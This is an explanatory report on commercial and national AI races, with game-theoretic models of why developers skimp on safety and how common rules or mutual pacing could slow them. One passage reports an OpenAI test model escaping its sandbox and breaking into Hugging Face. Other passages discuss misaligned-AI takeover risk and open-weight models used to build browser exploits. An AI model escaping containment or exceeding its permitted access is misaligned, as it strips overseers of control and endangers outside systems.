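# How competition between companies and between countries protects and endangers control over AI

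## Who is competing over AI, and what is there to control?

Companies and governments are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to gain money, military strength or influence from them. The current phase of this competition began in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and other companies rushed to launch their own. The products are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can now write software, analyse documents and work on a task for hours with little supervision. Only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time.

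Many researchers worry about this competition because it gives developers a reason to hurry and skimp on testing. But it also lets customers switch to another product when one is unreliable, and makes it harder for any single company or state to decide alone what happens to AI.

### The competitors

Three American companies lead the field in December 2026: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind develops Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its Grok models, are spending heavily to catch up. In China the best-known developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM).

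Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, or "weights", and run or modify the model. Leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so customers send requests over the internet to computers the developer controls and never hold a copy of the model.

All of these companies want customers, and they fight for them on price as well as quality. In November 2026 Anthropic brought out Claude Fable 5.2 at a lower price than before. Later that month OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, cut its own rates by 20% and, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), advertised about 5% of Fable's cost per task on a test of professional work. (OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting for that comparison, and Astra at a lower one.)

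Capital matters most to companies that have no other large business to fund them. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside investors, who favor companies with a leading model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* links the timing of Fable 5.2's release to Anthropic's stock-market debut the same month. The companies also bid against each other for researchers, sometimes with pay packages worth millions of dollars.

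Chips are the scarcest resource for Chinese developers because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones. In leaked remarks reported by the AI policy newsletter Transformer (*DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*), DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000.

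Governments have wider aims than companies. China's goal is to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American officials treat a lead over China as a matter of both national security and economic growth. Governments also buy AI for their armed forces and intelligence agencies, and companies compete for those contracts.

### How close they are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places in November 2026, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The top models of the previous generation were just as close. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's best model at 166, Anthropic's at 164 and another OpenAI model at 162. A rival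 index from the firm Artificial Analysis has Fable 5.2 ahead, but only at its maximum setting. At the next setting down, the leaders tie at 62, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Leads are also short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, the longest lead on Epoch AI's record. As of mid-2026, the second-longest was a little over three months.

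Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. At that rate, an 8-point lead would mean completing tasks about three times as long. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, used a different method and estimated a lag of 4.4 months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

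The true gap may be wider, since Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for the tests. In hacking skills, where a short lag is most worrying, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

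Estimates of the gap between the United States and China are similar. In April 2026, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put American computing power at about ten times China's and the American lead in what models can do at about seven months. All these numbers are inexact, and the tests behind them measure only part of what makes a model useful, but the estimated leads are all a matter of months. A leading company that stopped for half a year while its rivals carried on would probably lose its lead.

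### Two kinds of control

People who argue about this competition use "control" to mean two things. Control of AI systems is people's ability to direct, correct and stop them. Control of access is the power to decide who may use, copy or build powerful AI, and on what conditions.

OpenAI lost the first kind of control for a while in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, one of its internal models escaped its closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to understand what had happened, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 1*, and has since permanently deactivated the model. OpenAI exercised the second kind when it decided to offer GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to customers it had approved, as PYMNTS reported in November in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

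The two can conflict. The clearest example is the release of a model's weights. OpenAI could deactivate its escaped model because the model ran on computers within its reach. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people have copies on their own machines. The developer can't recall those copies or force an update, and Semafor notes that users can remove the guardrails.

Open-weight models can already be used to build cyberattacks. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that they had used GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Even if Z.ai came to regret releasing the model, it could do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

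The same fact appeals to users, because nobody can cut them off. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines keeps its sensitive data in-house and can adapt the model as it likes, although, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* points out, it also has to secure and update the model itself. Access is still unequal, because some models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration that Tom's Hardware cites calls for 64 or more specialised chips. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer decide who uses the model, and everyone is less able to stop the model if something goes wrong. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power may therefore welcome a release that someone who mainly fears dangerous AI opposes.

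### Careful or fast

A careful developer spends time and money on tests and safeguards before releasing a model. Most of the leading companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangers that include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because it could find unknown flaws in software and develop ways to exploit them, and concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI writes the framework, applies it to its own models and can amend it, so it faces competitive pressure at each step.

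Even without rivals, a developer that weighs only its own losses will spend less on safety than the public would want. This is because its models can create externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the person who acts. If criminals use a hastily released model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer's reputation may suffer and it may lose a lawsuit, but the patients bear most of the harm.

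Rivalry adds a second difficulty, which a table can show. Suppose developers A and B each have a model nearly ready. Each can be careful and test for a few more months, or be fast and release now. In each box, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
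| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by rushing ahead and taking the market. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by keeping up. So A does better by being fast whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both are fast and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, after a story of two suspects who each betray the other and both go to prison for longer than if they had kept quiet.

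The game changes if rushing ahead of a careful rival is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid untested models or because an accident would ruin the developer as well. A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, since 3 beats 2, but still prefers to be fast if B is fast. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both are fast. Which one comes about depends on what each expects the other to do.

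Two developers who would both rather be careful can end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will be careful. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, or 1 + 2*p*, while being fast is worth 2 whatever B does. Being careful is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. If being the only careful one were worth 0 instead of 1, *p* would have to exceed two thirds.

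Much of the dispute over AI races is about which of these tables is closer to the truth, and the remedy depends on the answer. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma shown here, a promise to be careful gives little assurance because each side gains by breaking it. The developers need a limit that binds every competitor at once, with a penalty large enough to change the payoffs. In the coordination game, good evidence that the other side is being careful can be enough to make each side careful too.

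More than 1,290 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. thezvi reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. That the companies would welcome a common way to slow down fits either table, so the endorsements don't settle which one they are in. (Formal race models, which allow for more competitors and for degrees of care, turn on similar questions.)

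### What being first is worth

The two tables differ only in the reward for rushing ahead of a careful rival. The size of that reward depends on first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from releasing or achieving something before rivals do.

In AI such an advantage could come from users, whose conversations and corrections help a company train its next model. It could also come from the difficulty of switching, since a business that has built its software and working habits around one model needs time, and perhaps money, to move to another. So far neither seems to have given any company a secure lead in capability. The company at the top of the rankings changes every few months, and prices keep falling. Tom's Hardware quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, as saying that organisations decide workload by workload whether to pay for closed models. If he is right, many customers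 are not tightly tied to one supplier.

The third source could be far stronger, because if a company's models speed up its own AI research, a three-month lead might grow instead of shrinking. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI concluded GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its publicly released models to do so. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" using around eight times DeepSeek's total effective computing power.

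It is uncertain whether leads will compound in this way, because research also needs chips and experiments that take time to run, and rivals have so far caught up quickly. If leads do compound, the 4 in the first table may be too low, and the temptation to move fast may be greater. But a developer could also lose control of an AI system that can improve its successors, and the developer would suffer in that disaster along with everyone else.

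## Why would developers who fear a catastrophe race?

Some of the people leading the competition say openly that it is going too fast. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) includes both answers. That September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his remark within a week of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra.

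A developer can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still race because it judges that slowing down alone would give up the lead and do little to prevent the catastrophe. Economists and philosophers have modeled this reasoning. In all of their models it can lead to a dangerous race, but the results differ on whether more competitors make the race worse and on what one developer's restraint would achieve.

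### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

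A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, and that one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, because who wins only matters if the AI works, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

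*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ*/(*en*) is above 1, every team is completely safe. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). With *µ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk with two teams disappears and the risk with five falls to 60%.

More teams make a catastrophe more likely here because a team's carelessness harms it only if it wins. In a larger field, each team wins less often, but the benefit of taking fewer precautions stays the same. The danger also depends on *µ*. Teams take no precautions at all when *µ* is close to zero, but when it is large, talent and resources mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

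As an exception, extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins a large race. With *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5% when *µ* = 6, but raises it from 56% to 72% when *µ* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them, for example through joint projects. They don't estimate *µ* or *e* for any real developer, so the percentages illustrate only the direction of each effect.

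### Racing for something not worth having

Developers also have limited chips, staff and money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that must divide such resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of building AGI first, while those put into safety delay AGI but lower the chance that it ends in "doom", a catastrophe for everyone.

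If one firm owned all the chips and employed all the researchers, slowing down would only postpone its own success. If the same resources were divided among ten firms, a firm that slowed down would probably lose to one of the other nine, so each firm would put a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry as a whole would move faster, and AGI would be more dangerous when it arrived.

A firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain on balance only if the number of firms in the market is below a critical level. Above that level, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm would suffer just as much from a catastrophe if it dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

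Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. Every firm loses 15 in a catastrophe, and the firm that builds AGI gains 10 if there isn't one. A firm without rivals would not build AGI, because its expected value is 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. But if a rival will build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects −7.5. A firm that joins the race with an even chance of winning faces the same risk of catastrophe but also has a one-in-four chance of gaining 10, so it expects −7.5 + 2.5 = −5, a smaller loss than from staying out.

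Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change the firm's choice. If it lowers the firm's payoff by 1,500 instead of 15, the firm still does 2.5 better by joining the race than by staying out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about when developers deploy AGI. The risk enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision, however large it is.

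That result is fragile, though. Suppose that by joining the race the firm raises the chance of doom from 50% to 55%. If the firm's payoff from doom is −15, it still joins, because its expected payoff is −6 if it joins and −7.5 if it stays out. If the payoff from doom is −1,500, it stays out. Fear can hold a developer back when its racing adds to the danger, and the more danger it adds, the stronger the restraint.

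In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few firms, more chips can make AGI safer because each firm can spend on safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of firms, more chips make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire when there are few firms and help when there are many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The model also supports the case for a publicly funded project that puts safety first, partly because private firms would respond by being more careful.

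The same reasoning could explain why company leaders call for regulation of an industry they are spending billions to expand. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep pace. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out in the UChicago Harris account that such calls may not be purely public-spirited.

### What a month of delay is worth

In November 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to estimate how much faster developers go than they would under a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, meaning work on stronger models, and keeps that share fixed throughout. Another 5% goes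 to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by AI Futures Project for regulating American developers, includes a worked example in which a lab at full speed spends half its computing power on capability research. In that case, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

The catastrophe in this model is a failure or loss of control caused by AI that pursues goals its developers never intended. Some of the danger comes from operating a powerful AI and grows every month. The rest comes from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research cuts both kinds of danger at every later stage to about 36% of what they would otherwise have been. A lab that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it also spends more months there exposed to danger. Delay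 is worthwhile only if the added knowledge reduces the danger by more than the extra months increase it.

To compare the two, Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole takeoff into a cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. If *V* is 1%, another month lowers *H* by 0.01. (Formally, *V* is the hazard that a small increase in the research share adds, divided by the months that it saves.)

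Each lab wants to maximize the product of three things:

(probability of survival) × (discount for waiting) × (*B* + *pΠ*)

A lab's business will be worth *B* at the end of the takeoff. The lab also has a probability *p* of winning *Π*, a prize for commercial leadership. It discounts the future at a rate *r* per month. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business and the prize.

Finishing first improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by e^*κ*, where *κ* measures how much a head start counts. Gan uses *κ* = 0.075, so a one-year lead makes the odds about 2.5 times as good. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55% of the time.

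Now suppose that *N* identical labs are level and one of them considers slowing down by another month. Its own models account for 1/*N* of the industry's danger, so the delay lowers the total hazard by *V*/*N*. But the lab loses *r* by waiting a month longer for its payoff, and its chance of winning the prize falls by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*² from 1/*N*. As a fraction of everything the lab expects to have at the end, the loss from the lower chance of winning is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* is the prize's share of the total value at stake in the industry.

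The lab keeps slowing down as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. It stops when

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

or, after multiplying both sides by *N*, when

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Under a common rule every lab slows down together. The hazard then falls by the full *V*, and nobody gains or loses ground in the contest for the prize. Waiting is the only cost left, so the labs should keep slowing until

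*V* = *r*

With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the racing formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. A racing lab therefore rejects any month of delay that would lower the hazard by less than about 8.3 percentage points, even though the labs together would benefit from any month that lowers it by more than 0.25 points.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

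The early months of delay remove the most danger, so *V* falls as the labs slow down. It reaches 8.3% while they are still going at full speed, but doesn't reach 0.25% until they have almost stopped:

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
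| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Even with a research share of only 0.06%, the takeoff ends after 69 months, because in the model the labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. By then it would have grown almost 3,000-fold. Such growth is hard to believe under a strict common rule, since investors pay for data centers partly because they expect the race to continue, and might fund far fewer. The takeoff would then last even longer, and the labs might prefer a looser rule.

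The prize and an externality keep the racing labs from slowing down. The externality is that each lab counts only a third of the danger that its haste creates. Which of the two matters more depends on which is removed first.

A common rule would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Removing the prize for speed accounts for 91% of that reduction if it happens first and 39% if it happens second, for an average of 65%. When the prize is removed first, the probability falls by 63 of the 69 percentage points, to 12%. If each lab instead first has to count all the danger its own research adds, while the prize stays, the threshold drops from 8.3% to 2.75% a month, the labs cut their research to 3.1%, and the probability falls to 33%. Removing the prize after that lowers it by the remaining 27 points.

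The figures differ this much because the prize and the externality multiply each other's effects. A lab that bears a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large. The prize or the externality alone gives a lab much less reason to race, so it races at full speed only when both are present.

### Does another competitor make it worse?

Gan's results for different numbers of labs point the same way as those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The racing threshold is 5.0% a month with two labs and 10.6% with four. Four labs would put everything not reserved for safety into capability research.

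But Mattias Polborn, who worked on the 2026 model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that paper's model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive but also more likely to cross an unknown threshold beyond which everyone is destroyed. The least restricted system determines the risk for everyone.

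A single developer would be more careful than two. Beyond two, however, each additional competitor makes the outcome safer if developers value winning less than they fear destruction. With more competitors, a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. The expected loss from that recklessness hardly changes, because a developer that destroys itself loses the same amount however many others it destroys.

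In one of Polborn's examples, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding destruction, and even a slightly stronger system has a large advantage. The formula puts the probability of catastrophe at about 42% with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. Even 21% is high, given how much more the developers value survival than winning.

The models' results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much a developer stands to lose from its own haste when others join. In Armstrong and colleagues' basic version, a team's carelessness matters only if the team wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more teams. In the main version of Gan's model, each of *N* labs accounts for 1/*N* of a fixed total danger. In both cases, every newcomer reduces what those already racing stand to lose from haste, but in Polborn's model it doesn't.

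Gan also considers a version in which the danger from each lab's models doesn't depend on how many labs there are. This seems more realistic for frontier AI, since a model that escapes from one company is no less dangerous because another company has one too. In this version, the incentive to win the prize is strongest with three labs and weakens as more join, so each lab may become more careful. The total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five, because the number of dangerous systems grows.

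Both results can be right. Competition among many developers may make each one a little less reckless while giving the world more chances of an accident. Polborn's model leaves out those extra chances because it assumes that a tenth developer adds no risk if it is no more reckless than the first nine. That assumption fits a danger with a single physical threshold, such as the possibility, feared by physicists in the 1940s, that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It fits less well when each company can make its own mistakes.

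### What would slow the labs down?

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. If one of Gan's three labs cut its research to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If the lab cut its research only to 10%, it would achieve a slightly larger share, 30%, of the benefit of a 10% limit for all.

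Gan's model is less encouraging than the UChicago Harris account, in which competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to a safer pace. In the model, how rivals react depends on how large the prize is compared with the value of staying in business. They slow down a little if the prize is relatively large and speed up if it is small. With the numbers in the main scenario, these two tendencies exactly cancel, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others and only a drastic one does.

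An unenforced promise by all three labs to slow down together wouldn't hold either. Once they had all slowed to 0.06%, another month of delay would be worth only 0.25% in reduced hazard. That is far below the 8.3% that a lab acting on its own requires, so each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Each lab therefore still faces the 8.3% threshold, and the race continues. Writing the same commitments into law would make them binding, but the labs would still face the same threshold and keep racing.

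Audits could still reduce the risk by getting labs to do more safety research, but the labs would use up part of the gain by speeding up. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk would be 4.1%. The labs also speed up if safety research becomes 25% more productive, so the risk ends at 66% instead of the 63% it would reach if they kept their pace. These calculations assume that the extra safety work gets done, and they don't measure how well the accord's auditors would spot a dangerous model.

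Without a common rule, Gan's labs adopt the slower pace only if every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. All the labs then advance together, so none can win the prize by moving faster. A lab that does more research also speeds up the others and raises the danger from the whole industry, so it has to weigh its full contribution to that danger against its own gain from finishing sooner. Each lab stops at *V* = *r*, as it would under a common rule.

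Real companies share far less than this. Releasing an open-weight model shows rivals the finished product but not necessarily how the developer made it, and the release usually comes after the developer has used the model itself. Even a short lag restores some of the advantage of being ahead. The theoretical model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would read the published findings too, and counts only the danger from misaligned AI. If criminals or hostile states could use the same findings to build weapons, publication might slow the race and still make the world more dangerous.

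### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% is a scenario's starting assumption, which nobody has estimated from data. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and repeats the analysis with 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Racing labs then delay only if a month of delay lowers the hazard by at least 1.7%. That is about seven times the threshold under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the 75% scenario. A common rule would cut the risk from 25% to 3.8%. Removing the prize accounts for 69% of that improvement if it is done first and 20% if it is done second. The average is 44%, so in this case the externality explains more of the improvement than the prize does.

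Surveys of AI researchers give even lower numbers, with medians of 5% to 10%, although they don't ask specifically about a takeoff at full speed. If the true figure were 10%, the value of a month at full speed would be 0.63%. That is below the 0.75% that discounting and the externality produce alone, so three labs would race at least this fast even without a prize. At 5%, the value of a month is 0.31%, just above the 0.25% threshold for a common rule, so the labs would gain only a little from slowing down together. The case for a drastic slowdown therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the takeoff is, but labs race faster than is good for them even at low levels of risk.

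The racing speed is also an assumption. Gan starts from labs that spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses the *κ* that makes this their best choice. The model therefore shows how much a head start would have to matter for labs to race at that speed, not that a prize drives real companies to do so. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would spend 8% on research and the risk would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would spend 95% and the risk would be 81%. A common rule is still much safer in both cases, because the prize has no effect when every lab moves at the same pace.

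The length of the takeoff has less effect than one might expect. If the takeoff would last 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 4%. If it would last less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes half the computing power the labs' best choice. If *κ* stays at 0.075, the labs race even harder in a very short takeoff, because each month is so dangerous that they have some reason to finish sooner.

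Whether safety research works matters more, because waiting helps in the model only through what safety researchers learn in the meantime. If they learned nothing, delay would only add months of exposure to danger, and labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

The model also fixes how much safety research each lab does, so it can't show whether competition makes labs skimp on it. Gan has little choice about this, because the labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff and would move their customers' computing power into safety if they could. The two earlier models are more useful for studying the temptation to cut corners on safety, though neither estimates how strong that temptation is for real companies.

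Leaving out customers also means that 69 months is the best pace only for the labs' own finances. A faster pace would bring the public useful AI sooner, but the public would also lose far more than the labs in a catastrophe, which favors a slower pace. The model can't be used to weigh these effects against each other. It shows only that labs acting separately go faster than they would if they chose a pace together, as long as they keep their findings private and safety research teaches them enough to make delay worthwhile.

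Developers in these models also have little chance to react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, point out that the firms in Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models decide only once, and the labs in Gan's model keep the same research share for the whole takeoff. Real companies can watch their rivals and change course. A company could slow down for a few months and speed up again if the others don't follow.

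## Could rivals slow down without being forced?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study whether two firms that care only about profit could slow down together without a government making them, because each expects that if it races, the other will too. The firms can do this if the race is dangerous enough and each finds out soon enough what the other is doing.

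### When pacing pays

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Safety, which includes alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good.

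A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of *α* per year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate, *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace, meaning they move exactly as fast as safety does, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no risk.

A profit of 1 a year that grows at a rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) today to a firm that discounts the future at a rate *r*. A constant hazard *λ* works like additional discounting, because the profits may end at any time. So for two firms that start level with each other and with safety:

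value of pacing = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

value of racing = 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 4% a year, racing brings 4% growth and pacing 2%, so both firms prefer to pace if racing carries a hazard of at least 2% a year. (When the hazard rises as capability pulls further ahead of safety, *λ* is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

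Pacing isn't necessarily an equilibrium, even though both firms prefer it. Suppose *α* is 10%, *β* is 6%, the hazard is 3%, and firm B would keep pacing whatever firm A did. If A raced while B advanced at half speed, A's profit would grow at 7% a year instead of 2%. The 5 points of extra growth outweigh the 3% hazard, so A would race. A holds back only if it expects B to notice and start racing too, because a joint race is worth less to A than both firms pacing.

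The same reasoning can keep a race going. If A expects B to race no matter what, slowing down costs A ground and buys little safety. With these numbers, the model has three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 2% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 2% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

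Above 5%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, because the danger depends on the leader's own model until the rival catches up. It is then no longer reasonable to expect everyone to race forever.

In the middle region the firms face a coordination problem, but the risk of slowing down first can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a slight lead slows down until its rival catches up. This is worthwhile if the rival then slows down too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start.

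Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms sacrifice less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the 2% cutoff in the example falls to 0.8% and the 5% cutoff falls to 2%. Gan's racing labs used up part of any improvement in safety research by speeding up. Firms that pace also speed up, but only as far as safety allows.

Whether the two firms slow down also depends on how far capability is ahead of safety at the start. If the gap is already large, a pause leaves both firms exposed to the danger of their existing models until safety catches up. That wait may be so long and risky that they prefer to keep racing, even at hazards that would have led them to slow down from a safer start.

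### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, is about a more drastic kind of restraint. In its model, each of two firms develops a technology at full speed until it stops permanently. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely enjoy their profits.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology will go no further than the point at which a firm would gain nothing by continuing even if its rival stood still. Suppose firms A and B have both reached that point and A stops. B sees this and stops too, because going further would add more danger than profit for B. A can predict this, so it has no reason to fear being overtaken.

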